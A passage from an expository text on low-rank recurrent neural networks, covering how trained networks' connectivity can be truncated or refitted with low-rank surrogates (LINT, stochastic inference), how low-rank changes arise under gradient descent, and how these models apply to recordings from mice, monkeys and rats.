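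The added low-rank matrix violated Dale's law, the rule that a neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets. To fix this, Cimeša and colleagues deleted the low-rank entries wherever the original network had no connection. The remaining entries were too weak to reverse the sign of any connection, and the results did not change. The predictions also held when firing was partly synchronized or regular, as long as rates were averaged over times longer than the time constants of the neurons and synapses. They used the rate theory to find oscillations and slow dynamics in spiking networks, and to build spiking networks that perform nonlinear computations. The theory does not cover computations that depend on the precise timing of spikes, because it describes only averaged rates.

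### Rank and the dimensionality of activity

Recordings of thousands of neurons in the mouse visual cortex show activity spread over many dimensions. Researchers usually measure this spread with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the space of firing rates and orders them by how much variance they explain. In these recordings, the variance explained declines slowly from one component to the next, approximately as a power law. This looks like evidence against a theory in which a few latent variables describe the activity.

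Low rank limits the dimensionality of the activations but not of the firing rates. The transfer function acts on each neuron separately and can bend a flat plane of activations into a surface that extends in many directions. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a network in which both the latent dynamics and the spread of the firing rates can be calculated exactly.

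Their neurons sit at random angles θᵢ on a ring, and the weight from neuron j to neuron i is (π√2/N) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − 45°), so each neuron most strongly excites the neurons 45 degrees ahead of it. The cosine of a difference expands into a sum of two products, so the matrix has rank two. The transfer function is a step, with rate 1 when the activation is zero or more and rate 0 when it is negative.

Neuron i has activation κ₁ cos θᵢ + κ₂ sin θᵢ, so the half of the ring closest to the direction of κ is active. Together these neurons produce a recurrent input of length √2, pointing 45 degrees ahead of κ. It has one unit along κ and one unit perpendicular to it. With r for the length of κ and ψ for its angle, the dynamics are

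dr/dt = 1 − r

dψ/dt = 1/r.

The latent state approaches a circle of radius 1 and travels around it once every 2π time constants.

Each activation is now a sine wave in time, and all the activations lie exactly in a plane. Each neuron is on for half of the cycle and off for the other half, so its firing rate is a square wave. A square wave is a sum of sine waves at one, three, five and all higher odd multiples of the basic frequency, with amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. Each of these frequencies adds two dimensions to the firing rates. The first two dimensions contain 81% of the variance, but it takes nine to reach 95% and about 40 to reach 99%. In an infinitely large network, no finite number of dimensions contains all the variance, even though the network has only two latent variables and no noise.

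How quickly the variance declines depends on the transfer function as well as on the number of latent variables. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture that for D latent variables spread evenly over a sphere, the variance of the n-th component declines as n to the power −α, with

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(D − 1).

Here p is 0 for a step function and 1 for a threshold-linear function, which is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. Simulations with two, three and four latent variables agreed with the formula. Earlier recordings of spontaneous activity in mice gave an α of about 1.14, for which the formula gives about 8 latent variables if neurons are step functions and about 22 if they are threshold-linear. The decline alone therefore does not determine D.

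Schmutz and colleagues estimated D from recordings of about 19,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex. They trained a model to predict the activity of one group of neurons from that of another through a small set of latent variables, followed by a single nonlinearity for each neuron. The table gives the number of dimensions that this model and a model without nonlinearities need to explain 95% of the explainable variance.

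| Recording | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The nonlinearity makes a clear difference for gratings. Schmutz and colleagues also count spontaneous activity as low-dimensional activity that individual neurons transform nonlinearly, but the linear model does almost as well by this measure. For natural images, the linear model needs fewer dimensions only because it explains less of the variance. Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear model's high number of dimensions may be partly due to the difficulty of training it on a few hours of recordings.

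Low-rank connectivity is therefore compatible with high-dimensional firing rates. It is even compatible with high-dimensional activations, because external inputs add their own dimensions to those of the output vectors. For example, responses to natural images could have dozens of dimensions because the images do, whatever the rank of the recurrent connections.

For the same reason, low-dimensional activations are weak evidence for low-rank connectivity. The latent variables that Schmutz and colleagues found for gratings resembled the sine and cosine of the grating's angle. Neurons could get these signals from the stimulus without recurrent connections. Spontaneous activity is recorded without a changing visual stimulus, but visual cortex still receives input from other brain areas, and the latent variables in these recordings were correlated with the mouse's running speed.

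## How much of a trained network's computation survives when its rank is cut

After unconstrained training, a network's connectivity J is the sum of a random initial matrix J₀ and a learned change ΔJ. Researchers have cut the rank of such networks in different ways. Truncating J as a whole keeps its R largest singular components, whether they come from J₀ or ΔJ. Truncating only ΔJ leaves J₀ untouched, but requires the saved initial weights. A third method keeps only the directions of J found to affect activity during the task, whatever their singular values. In each case, the modeler runs the reduced network on the task without retraining it. The functional rank is the smallest rank at which the network still meets a stated criterion. For similar networks and tasks, reported functional ranks range from 2 to almost the full rank.

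### Truncating the learned change

Schuessler and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on the flip-flop, context-dependent decision and delayed discrimination tasks, then truncated ΔJ. As before, g is the strength of the random starting weights J₀.

At g = 0, a network starts without recurrent connections, so ΔJ is the whole recurrent weight matrix. In these networks, the loss fell to nearly zero at rank 2 for the flip-flop task, rank 4 for the context-dependent decision and rank 6 for delayed discrimination. Two singular values were much larger than the rest in the flip-flop networks, which have to store two bits, while the singular values declined more gradually in the other two tasks.

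Networks can solve these tasks at lower ranks than those found by truncation. When Ostojic's laboratory limited the rank during training, rank one was enough for a context-dependent decision and rank two for delayed discrimination. The two groups set up the tasks somewhat differently, but unconstrained gradient descent also need not find the lowest-rank solution. Fitting a low-rank network to the activity of a trained one can also succeed at a lower rank than truncation.

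Networks that started from random connections gave similar results. Schuessler and colleagues defined the functional rank as the rank at which the loss drops below 5% of its value before training. The functional rank, averaged over five networks for each setting, was between 2 and 10 in all three tasks. It increased with g in the flip-flop task and changed less in the other two.

The learned change, ΔJ, is small compared with J₀, whose size (the square root of the sum of squared weights) is g√N, or 14.4 for 256 neurons and g = 0.9. The size of ΔJ does not grow with N, and it shrinks as g increases. Schuessler and colleagues therefore suspected that J₀ amplifies the effect of ΔJ. To test this, they shuffled the entries of J₀, which preserves its statistics but destroys any relation to ΔJ. Performance dropped sharply in all three tasks unless J₀ was very weak.

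So the learned change works only with the particular random matrix it was trained with. In the networks Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed, however, the structured part is independent of the random part, so a large network would work about as well with another random matrix of the same strength.

### Why gradient descent produces low-rank changes

A linear network with one input and one readout is simple enough to show how the low rank arises. Schuessler and colleagues gave it a constant input of 1 and trained only J, so that the output z would reach a target z* by the end of a long trial. Let the input vector I and the readout vector w have length one, and let 1 stand for the identity matrix. The activity then settles at

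x = (1 − J)⁻¹I, with output z = wᵀx.

A small change dJ in the weights changes the output by

dz = aᵀ dJ x, with a = (1 − Jᵀ)⁻¹w.

The entry aᵢ is the amount by which a little extra input to neuron i would raise the output, including its effects through the recurrent connections. Gradient descent on the loss (z* − z)²/2 therefore follows

dJ/dτ = (z* − z) a xᵀ,

where the learning time τ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Every step adds an outer product, which has rank one. The sum of all steps can have a higher rank only if a or x changes direction during training.

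Start with J₀ = 0. At first a = w and x = I, so the change is

ΔJ ≈ τz* wIᵀ.

The readout vector serves as the output vector, and the input vector serves as the selection vector. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose the same arrangement by hand for a network that responds to one stimulus and ignores another.

As these connections grow, the activity acquires a part along w, and a acquires a part along I. Because w and I are random vectors, they are nearly perpendicular in a large network, and

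x ≈ I + τz* w

a ≈ w + τz* I.

Putting these into the equation for dJ/dτ and keeping the lowest power of τ for each outer product gives

ΔJ ≈ τz* wIᵀ + ½(τz*)² (wwᵀ + IIᵀ) + ⅓(τz*)³ Iwᵀ.

All of these terms combine just two vectors, so the rank can never exceed two. The second singular value also stays small. The product of the two singular values equals the absolute value of the determinant of the four coefficients, which is |¼ − ⅓|(τz*)⁴, or (τz*)⁴/12. Dividing by the first singular value, τz*, leaves

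s₂ ≈ (τz*)³/12.

The first singular value grows in proportion to learning time, while the second appears only at third order in learning time. The first brings the output to its target, and learning stops, before the second can become large.

For J₀ = 0, we can also calculate the result of training without this approximation. With a target of 0.5, the final singular values are about 0.43 and 0.006. With a target of 2, they are about 0.85 and 0.05, and deleting the second component lowers the output only from 2 to 1.95. In simulations with 1,024 neurons, Schuessler and colleagues likewise found that truncating ΔJ to rank one did not increase the loss.

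Random starting weights change the two vectors but not the argument. With B = (1 − J₀)⁻¹, the first-order term becomes

ΔJ ≈ τz* (Bᵀw)(BI)ᵀ.

The selection vector BI is the activity that the input evokes through the random connections. The output vector Bᵀw has larger entries for neurons whose activity reaches the readout, either directly or through those connections. Although J₀ has full rank, the change still has rank one at first, and its second singular value again starts at third order.

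This alignment explains the amplification. In a large network with g below 1, the squared length of both BI and Bᵀw is

β = 1/(1 − g²),

and the output grows β² times as fast as without J₀. To first order, the network reaches its target at τ = 1/β² with a change whose size is only z*/β. At g = 0.6, learning takes 41% of the time and needs a change 64% as large. Shuffling J₀ removes the alignment, and the output falls to 1/β² of its target. That is 41% at g = 0.6 and less than 4% at g = 0.9. Simulations of the linear network showed the same pattern, but the numbers deviated noticeably from these first-order predictions, especially for larger targets.

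The random connections J₀ can also make a task learnable. Schuessler and colleagues trained a linear network to produce a cosine wave after a brief input, with the input vector set equal to the readout vector. Oscillation requires rank two, but without J₀ gradient descent could use only one vector, and learning failed. With g = 0.4 or 0.8, J₀ supplied further directions, and the network learned an approximate oscillation.

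Real tasks vary over time and involve nonlinear neurons. In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, Pellegrino and colleagues derived a bound that covers this case. The gradient is then a sum over all moments of the trial,

Σₜ a(t) φ(x(t))ᵀ,

apart from constant factors. The vector a(t), called the adjoint, contains the sensitivity of the loss to a small disturbance of each neuron at time t. Backpropagation through time computes it. The r-th singular value of the gradient is at most the largest singular value of the firing rates times the r-th singular value of the adjoint, and the same holds with the two exchanged. A gradient is therefore close to low rank if either the firing rates or the adjoint stay close to a few dimensions. In the simulations of Pellegrino and colleagues, the singular values of both fell off roughly exponentially, even in a chaotic network.

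The bound applies to a single gradient, and thousands of low-rank gradients could still add up to a high-rank change if their directions kept shifting. Pellegrino and colleagues bound the rank of the accumulated weights only for linear networks. If the initial matrix J₀ has rank R₀ and the network has p inputs and d outputs, the rank of the weights never exceeds 2R₀ + p + d. With J₀ = 0, one input and one output, this gives 2, which agrees with the calculation above. If J₀ has full rank, the bound is larger than N and does not restrict the rank. For nonlinear networks that start from random weights, the evidence that the total change has low rank still comes mainly from training such networks and examining the result.

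### Truncating the whole matrix

Schuessler and colleagues compared both kinds of truncation in a larger network, with two layers of 256 units each, on a language task. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent architecture with gates that control what each unit stores and forgets. It classified sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long on average, as positive or negative. The data set contained 6,920 sentences for training and 872 for validation.

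The recurrent weights of both layers and the input weights of the second layer were truncated at the same time. When only the changes made by training were truncated and the random starting weights were kept, rank 10 was enough to restore the trained network's accuracy. When the complete matrices were truncated, coming close to that accuracy took more than half of the full rank of 256.

Size explains part of the difference. The singular values of a large square random matrix with entries of variance g²/N range from zero to about 2g. At g = 0.9 the largest is 1.8 and about a third exceed 1, so a learned component of size 1 does not stand out. In a very large network, adding an independent rank-one matrix of that size would raise the largest singular value only from 1.80 to 1.81, and its singular vectors would still point mostly in random directions. Truncation keeps the components with the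 largest singular values, so it retains a lot of random structure along with the learned part.

In the LSTM, the random components are also too large to drop without consequences. Each truncated matrix has 1,024 rows and 256 columns, because every unit has four sets of weights. With the starting weights that Schuessler and colleagues used, all 256 singular values of such a random matrix lie between about 0.6 and 1.7, so removing half of them changes the matrix considerably.

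The difference also arises because the effect of ΔJ depends on J₀. In the linear network, deleting J₀ while keeping ΔJ has the same first-order effect as shuffling J₀, and the output again falls to 1/β² of the target. Truncating J damages J₀ in a similar way, even if every learned component survives. J can therefore have a high functional rank even when the learned change has a very low rank.

Schuessler and colleagues suggest compressing networks by storing only the truncated change and regenerating J₀ from the seed of the random number generator. For each matrix in the LSTM, a rank-10 change takes 12,800 numbers to store instead of 262,144.

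The LSTM result depends on how the network was trained. Schuessler and colleagues chose a learning rate low enough for the loss to decrease smoothly. At higher learning rates, the loss became erratic, and the learned changes had a much higher effective rank and replaced the initial weights. The researchers add that penalties on large weights may also alter the result.

The initial weights also affect how much training changes a network. *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits* (2024) distinguishes a rich regime, in which training substantially changes the network's activity and representations, from a lazy regime, in which it changes them only slightly. Initial weights with small variance may lead to rich learning, while those with large variance may lead to lazy learning. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), recurrent networks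 that started from low-rank weights learned in a richer regime than those that started from high-rank weights. That study inferred the regime from activity patterns rather than from changes in the weights.

A small weight change can still have a large effect. The output of a linear network grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. A ΔJ much smaller than J₀ can produce an eigenvalue near 1, and in a nonlinear network it can create new fixed points. Schuessler and colleagues point out that the usual approximation for lazy learning, which treats the network's function as linear in its weight changes, fails in such cases.

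### Does a low-rank change give a low-rank explanation?

Suppose that training adds a rank-one change (1/N)mnᵀ to J₀. In a linear network, the activity at equilibrium is

x = κBm + uBI, with κ = (1/N)nᵀx.

This has the same form as in a pure rank-one network. A single latent variable describes the learned feedback even though the full connectivity matrix does not have low rank. The random connections only replace m with Bm and I with BI. Someone who knows J₀ can calculate these vectors and their overlaps with n, which determine how κ depends on the input.

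Before the network reaches equilibrium, κ can also depend on the patterns that activity along m produces in the random connections, which is how a rank-one change can cause oscillations. Predicting the activity can therefore take more variables than the rank of ΔJ, which is the number of feedback signals that training added. In a nonlinear network, the matrix that replaces B also depends on the neurons' gains, so it changes with the network's state.

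The shuffling experiments suggest that J₀ is more than background noise, because a shuffled version would work equally well if the random connections only added variability. ΔJ alone describes what training changed, which is useful for studying learning, but it does not give a complete flow field in a few variables, as a pure low-rank network does. Nobody knows a brain's connectivity before learning, so its current connectivity cannot be split into J₀ and ΔJ.

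### Rank over the course of learning

The change from the beginning to the end of training can have low rank even if the weights took a complicated path. Pellegrino and colleagues studied the path itself by stacking the weight matrices from successive trials into a three-dimensional array, or tensor. The tensor has rank R if the matrix on trial k is

J⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵣ cᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾ aᵣbᵣᵀ, with r running from 1 to R.

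Here aᵣ and bᵣ are fixed vectors, and only the coefficients cᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾ change from trial to trial. This is a stronger condition than low matrix rank on every trial. For example, if J had rank one throughout learning but its output vector slowly turned through many directions, the tensor rank would be high. If the tensor rank is low, learning only rescales a few fixed components, and one can follow the flow field in the same coordinates from the first trial to the last.

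Turning components up or down can still change the dynamics qualitatively. For example, it can make a rank-one network bistable.

Pellegrino and colleagues applied the idea to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of macaques that gradually learned to reach for targets despite a force pushing their hand off course. The researchers fitted recurrent networks to this activity and tested them on blocks of time points and trials left out of the fit. A network with five components predicted the held-out activity about as well as one whose weights could change freely on every trial.

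The five-component result is limited evidence because it concerns only the effect of learning, which accounts for little of the activity in these data. A network with the same weights on all trials explained only about 5% less of the variance than one whose weights could change between trials. The method also assumes that the external input depends only on the type of trial, so it fits any change in input during learning as a change in the recurrent weights. Pellegrino and colleagues acknowledge that external inputs to unconnected neurons could always produce the same activity.

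The result was clearer in a simulation of the same task, where the weights are known. An unconstrained network first learned to reach, which changed its weights by a matrix of rank three. It then adapted to the force over 100 trials and readapted after the force ended. This stage changed the weights by a tensor of rank two, along different directions from the first stage, so five components are enough for both stages. When Pellegrino and colleagues fitted their model to the network's activity alone, adding components beyond the fifth did not improve its predictions.

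For linear networks, they also prove that the tensor rank is at most (2R₀ + p + d)², where R₀ is the initial rank and p and d are the numbers of inputs and outputs. This bound is 4 when J₀ = 0 and the network has one input and one output. They tested a linear network with an initial rank of three, two inputs and two outputs, for which the bounds are 10 for the matrix rank and 100 for the tensor rank. The ranks were far lower when they counted only components of appreciable size.

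### Finding the directions that a task uses

Singular values measure the size of each component of J, but even a large component has no effect if the task never produces activity along its input direction. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) instead look for directions whose removal changes the flow along the network's usual trajectories.

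Deleting the direction of a unit vector a from the output side of J leaves the matrix J − a(aᵀJ). At a state x, the recurrent input Jφ(x) then loses its component along a. This loss is largest when a is parallel to Jφ(x) and zero when a is perpendicular to it. At any single state, the direction of Jφ(x) is therefore the only output direction needed to preserve the recurrent input.

Krause and colleagues calculate this direction at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories. They weight each direction by how much removing it changes the dynamics, then apply principal component analysis to the weighted directions. The resulting operative column dimensions are the main directions of recurrent input during the task. A similar procedure on the selection side gives operative row dimensions, the main firing-rate patterns that the recurrent weights must respond to. Keeping only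 the first k dimensions of either kind gives a matrix of rank at most k.

They tested the method on networks of 100 noisy tanh neurons trained either on a version of the context-dependent decision task or to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by the input. They counted performance as preserved if the error was at most four times that of the full network. The table compares how many singular components and how many operative dimensions were needed to meet this criterion. The figures for singular components come from one example network per task, while those for operative dimensions summarize 20 networks per task.

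| Task | Largest singular components | Operative column dimensions | Operative row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine wave generation | 86 | 29 | 41 |

Truncation by singular value also gave erratic results. In one network for context-dependent integration, the error jumped when Krause and colleagues increased the rank from 60 to 61. The two truncated networks had nearly the same flow except in the region the activity crosses at the start of a trial. At rank 61, the altered flow in that region sent the activity toward the wrong choice, and the flow elsewhere could not correct the mistake. A network that performs well at one rank can fail at the next, so success at a single rank is an unreliable measure. Performance changed more smoothly with operative dimensions, although adding only the first few often made it worse.

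Operative dimensions succeed partly because of how they are defined. If the firing rates during a task stay within K dimensions, so does the recurrent input, because J is linear. Deleting all the other output directions then leaves those trajectories unchanged, even if J has full rank. In these networks, fewer than ten dimensions contained over 95% of the variance in activations, so it is not very surprising that a small set of output directions was sufficient. However, the networks needed 15 and 29 column dimensions, which suggests that directions with little variance still mattered. The reduced networks also had to perform with noise, which pushes activity off the average trajectories.

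The number of operative dimensions increased with task complexity. When Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce up to five sine waves at once, both the number of operative dimensions and the dimensionality of the activity rose with the number of waves.

The method can also separate parts of a computation. In the context-dependent task, the researchers calculated operative dimensions separately for each context and each choice. Networks that kept only the dimensions from one context performed poorly in the other, but dimensions from one choice worked comparatively well for the other choice. The networks therefore used largely different parts of J to integrate evidence in the two contexts and reused much of the same connectivity for both choices. Inspecting the weights or individual neurons did not reveal this division.

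In other trained networks, individual neurons are more informative. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to turn random input into sequences with the statistics of a hidden Markov model, a system that jumps at random between a few hidden states. They mention that unconstrained networks may rely on a low-rank component, but trace the jumps in their own networks to a small set of "kick neurons", whose role they confirmed by intervening on them. Rank does not capture this kind of organization, because an outer product has rank one whether its loadings are spread over all neurons or concentrated in a few.

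Operative dimensions reproduce the original network's flow only near the states used to compute them. When Krause and colleagues sampled states at random instead of along the trajectories, the reduced networks performed much worse at the same rank. New inputs may also drive activity into regions where the deleted connections matter. Tests on familiar trials cannot detect this problem, and the results of *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* suggest that it occurs when connectivity is truncated by singular value.

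## Fitting a low-rank network to the activity of another network

Truncation and operative dimensions both remove part of a trained network's weights. Another approach is to train a second, low-rank network to reproduce the original network's activity, then analyze this surrogate instead. Fitting the surrogate requires the original's activity but not its weights, so neuroscientists can also use the method on brain recordings. Valente and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories).

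### The procedure

LINT gives the surrogate one neuron for every observed neuron. For an artificial network, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its task and save the inputs and every neuron's activation over time.
2. Create a network with the same number of neurons and a recurrent matrix of rank one, and give it the same inputs.
3. Train its output, selection and input vectors by backpropagation through time, so that its firing rates match the saved ones.
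4. Repeat with higher ranks until the fit stops improving noticeably, and keep the lowest rank that is good enough.
5. Analyze the surrogate's latent variables, flow field and loadings like those of any other low-rank network.

The loss in the third step is

L = Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σₜ [φ(xᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾(t)) − φ(x̂ᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾(t))]²,

where c runs over trials or task conditions, x is the original's activation and x̂ is the surrogate's. The correct answers to the task do not appear in this loss, which makes a separate check possible. One can attach the original's readout weights to the surrogate, without any further training, and see whether it performs the task. A surrogate could reproduce most of the activity and still fail this check if it missed a small component that determines the choice.

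Valente and colleagues first tested LINT on low-rank networks of 512 neurons trained on four tasks. The networks it fitted explained between 91% and 98% of the variance in the original activity and performed the tasks with the original readouts, although LINT recovered the individual weights much less accurately than the activity.

### Surrogates for full-rank networks

They then trained networks without a rank limit on the context-dependent decision task and delayed match-to-sample, until the networks were correct on every trial. For the context-dependent task, rank-one surrogates reproduced the activity accurately, and higher ranks barely improved the fit. Truncating the original matrix required rank 4 or 5 for comparable accuracy, and much higher ranks for networks trained with other settings. For delayed match-to-sample, rank-two surrogates were sufficient, and truncation again did much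 worse. The surrogates also performed both tasks when used with the original readouts. Ostojic's laboratory found the same ranks sufficient when it limited the rank during training.

The earlier linear network with random weights J₀ and a learned change (1/N)mnᵀ shows how a surrogate can reproduce a network's activity at a lower rank than truncation needs. The network's activity settles at x = κBm + uBI, where B = (1 − J₀)⁻¹. A rank-one surrogate with output vector Bm, input vector BI and the same selection vector n has exactly this equilibrium, even though the original matrix has full rank, because Bm and BI already include the effect of the random connections. Truncation keeps the original input vector I but discards many of the random connections that turn I into BI.

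The surrogate's input vector therefore differs from the original's. In a large linear network with random weights of strength g, the correlation between I and BI is √(1 − g²), or 0.80 at g = 0.6 and 0.44 at g = 0.9. A neuron's loading in BI combines the input it receives directly with the input that reaches it through other neurons.

Experimenters usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. To imitate this, Valente and colleagues fitted surrogates to the activity of random subsets of a full-rank network's neurons. Surrogates without a rank limit fit slightly better than rank-one surrogates when all neurons were available, but rank-one surrogates were more reliable with small subsets and still fit well with as few as 1% of the neurons.

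In a low-rank network, all neurons reflect the same few latent variables and inputs, so a small sample of neurons can be enough to reconstruct those variables and inputs. But in the surrogate, the sampled neurons alone have to generate the recurrent feedback that the whole network generates in the original. A connection between two neurons in the surrogate therefore also includes the effect of many indirect routes through unobserved neurons. Kim and colleagues avoid a one-to-one correspondence between model neurons and recorded neurons by treating the recorded neurons as a sample from a larger circuit.

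### Silencing neurons in the original network

A good fit shows that a low-rank network can produce the same activity, but the original network might produce it in another way. Valente and colleagues tested for this possibility by using the low-rank network to predict the effects of silencing particular neurons in the original.

Grouping the neurons of a rank-one surrogate for the context-dependent task by their loadings gave three populations. Two, A and B, had strong loadings on the context cues' input vectors. The cues changed the gains of A and B in opposite ways, which is the gain-switching mechanism of trained rank-one networks. The same neurons in the original network had the same pattern of gain changes.

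In the surrogate, silencing either population impaired performance in only one context. Each surrogate neuron corresponds to one neuron in the original network, so Valente and colleagues could silence the same neurons there. The original's performance also fell only in the predicted context. They could not have chosen these neurons from the original's input vectors, in which the populations are not apparent. As in the linear example, this may be because part of a cue's effect on a neuron arrives through recurrent connections.

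This is stronger evidence than a good fit because the surrogate was trained only on activity from the intact network. Zhang and colleagues constructed networks with identical activity but different mechanisms. A surrogate would fit such networks equally well, but the networks could respond differently to silencing. The prediction was also specific, since silencing a population in the original network could have impaired performance in both contexts, in neither, or in the wrong one.

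The test showed which neurons are necessary for the original network's performance in each context, but it left much of the surrogate's flow field unchecked because many different flow fields could lead to the same loss of performance. A stricter test would measure how strongly early and late evidence affect the network's output after silencing. In the two-population example from the section on context, for instance, the network should gradually lose earlier evidence in the context where it can still do the task. Partial silencing or brief stimulation would also produce graded effects to compare with the surrogate's.

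### Recordings from monkeys

Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to Mante, Sussillo and colleagues' recordings from the two macaques that performed the color and motion task. The neurons came from the frontal eye field, part of the prefrontal cortex, and the experimenters had not recorded them all at the same time. Valente and colleagues averaged each neuron's smoothed firing rate over the correct trials of each of 72 conditions, kept the 12 largest principal components and subtracted each neuron's average over conditions. They fitted surrogates to 64 conditions and tested them on the other eight, chosen at random.

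| | Monkey A | Monkey F |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 727 | 574 |
| R² of the rank-one surrogate on held-out conditions | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Neurons with small loadings, silenced with little effect | 570 | 389 |
| Remaining neurons | 157 | 185 |

Higher ranks only slightly raised R², the share of variance that the surrogate explains. With an added linear readout, the rank-one surrogates also performed the task, so the activity they reproduced encoded the monkeys' choices. Their output vectors closely matched the choice axis that an established statistical method finds in the same data. That method requires the experimenter to specify the choice in advance, whereas the surrogates generated it through their recurrent connections.

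The R² values are moderate, even though data preparation had already removed much of the hard-to-predict variation. The held-out conditions also combined the same kinds of motion, color and context as the others, so they did not test unfamiliar situations. Valente and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical methods can fit these data better, but those methods don't identify a dynamical system that could generate the activity.

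The surrogates' loadings had heavy tails, with most neurons having small loadings and a few having very large ones. Their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution, ranged from 4.9 to 62.7. The surrogates for task-trained networks did not have these tails. A single Gaussian population therefore describes the heavy-tailed surrogates poorly, though the exact equations for the latent variable still hold.

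Valente and colleagues silenced the neurons with small loadings in the surrogates, and the surrogates still worked. This is not surprising, because these neurons contribute little to κ by construction. The more informative finding is that they make up 78% of the neurons in one surrogate and 68% in the other, which suggests that a minority of the neurons supports the computation. The corresponding neurons were not silenced in the monkeys, so whether the monkeys could do without them is an open question.

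The fits also assume that the frontal eye field receives no choice signal from another brain area. The surrogates received only two sensory signals and two context cues, so they had to generate the choice themselves. If another area made the decision and sent the result to the frontal eye field along some vector m, the recorded neurons would carry a choice signal without having produced it. A surrogate could still reproduce this activity by creating recurrent feedback along m. Valente and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates with different inputs to single trials and comparing them, or modeling several areas at once.

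### Noise and single trials

Averaging over trials hides the differences between repetitions of the same condition. Fitting single trials is harder because a deterministic surrogate has to explain all these differences by its initial state or its inputs. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, added noise to the latent dynamics instead. In the present notation, with W for an R-by-R matrix of noise strengths and ξ for white noise, their model is

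dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) nᵀφ(mκ) + Wξ(t),

where m and n now stand for N-by-R matrices with one column for each latent variable. The model can also receive inputs, and it can produce spike counts as well as continuous signals.

The latent path on each trial is unknown, so the fit must consider many possible paths. Pals and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, which follows a set of candidate states called particles. At each time step, the algorithm moves every particle to a new state using both the network's prediction and the latest data. It weights each particle by how well its new state explains the data, correcting for how that state was chosen. Before the next step, it tends to copy particles with large weights and drop those with small ones. The product of the average weights at each time step estimates the probability of the recording under the model. Training adjusts the connectivity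 and noise to raise a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability.

In a test with a noisy rank-two oscillator, the fitted network recovered the oscillation and the amount of noise. The noise estimate was wrong if the particles' movements didn't depend on the latest data or if there were too few particles.

Allowing noise in the fitted network can greatly reduce the number of latent variables it needs. Pals and colleagues fitted one minute of electroencephalography, voltages recorded from 64 electrodes on the scalp, with only three latent variables. The best earlier method, which fits deterministic networks, needed 16 to generate signals of similar quality. Pals and colleagues suspect that simple dynamics with noise can explain data that would otherwise require complicated deterministic chaos. The rank of a surrogate therefore depends on both the recording and what the model attributes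 to noise.

The method also worked on spikes. A rank-three network fitted to about 850 seconds of spikes from rat hippocampus generated new activity with realistic statistics. Its latent variables oscillated in step with the local electrical field, a signal that Pals and colleagues had not used in the fit. A rank-five network fitted to spikes from the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque, with the target position as input, predicted the speed and direction of reaches with an R² of 0.90. It also generated plausible activity for reach directions missing from the data.

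The model assumes that noise enters only along the output vectors. Independent noise in each neuron would push the activity out of the span of these vectors, so the latent equation would no longer fully describe the dynamics. Pals and colleagues argue that shared noise is a reasonable model of unobserved inputs, but they adopted it partly for convenience.

### Finding every fixed point

Numerical searches for fixed points, like that of Sussillo and Barak, can miss some of them. Pals and colleagues found a way to guarantee a complete list for low-rank networks whose transfer function consists of straight pieces. Take two neurons with m = (1, 1), n = (6, −6) and a threshold-linear transfer function, with thresholds of 1 and 2. Without noise, their latent variable obeys

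dκ/dt = −κ + 3 max(κ − 1, 0) − 3 max(κ − 2, 0).

The thresholds divide the line into three ranges, and the flow is linear in each.

| Range of κ | Active neurons | dκ/dt | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | −κ | 0, stable |
| Between 1 and 2 | Neuron 1 | 2κ − 3 | 1.5, unstable |
| Above 2 | Both | 3 − κ | 3, stable |

We can find all the fixed points by solving one linear equation per range and discarding any solution outside its range. Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive states, but neuron 2 is never active alone because it has the higher threshold.

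At rank R, each neuron's threshold is a line, plane or higher-dimensional hyperplane that cuts the latent space in two. N such cuts create at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + …

regions, where the sum of binomial coefficients continues up to the number of ways to choose R neurons from N. For 100 neurons and rank two, this gives 5,051 regions instead of the 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations. In a trained rank-two network with an approximate ring attractor, this search found all 17 fixed points, while an approximate method with the same number of matrix inversions usually missed some.

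The amount of computation still rises quickly with rank. For 512 neurons, the maximum number of regions is about 131,000 at rank two, 22 million at rank three and 290 billion at rank five. An approximate method can be faster in some cases, and one can limit its search to the regions that low-rank activity can reach. Even a complete list of fixed points describes only the surrogate, so if the surrogate fits poorly, its fixed points can differ from those of the recorded circuit.

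### One model for many conditions

LINT and the method of Pals and colleagues use the same recurrent weights for all trials. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* let the strengths of fixed components change during learning, and at low ranks its networks predicted held-out activity better than matrix and tensor decompositions without dynamics. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) allows larger changes. It uses a feedforward network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a short list of numbers for each trial into the output and selection vectors of a low-rank recurrent network. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and the lists together so that the recurrent network reproduces the activity on each trial. Trials with similar dynamics can then have similar lists, and all trials help train the same hypernetwork.

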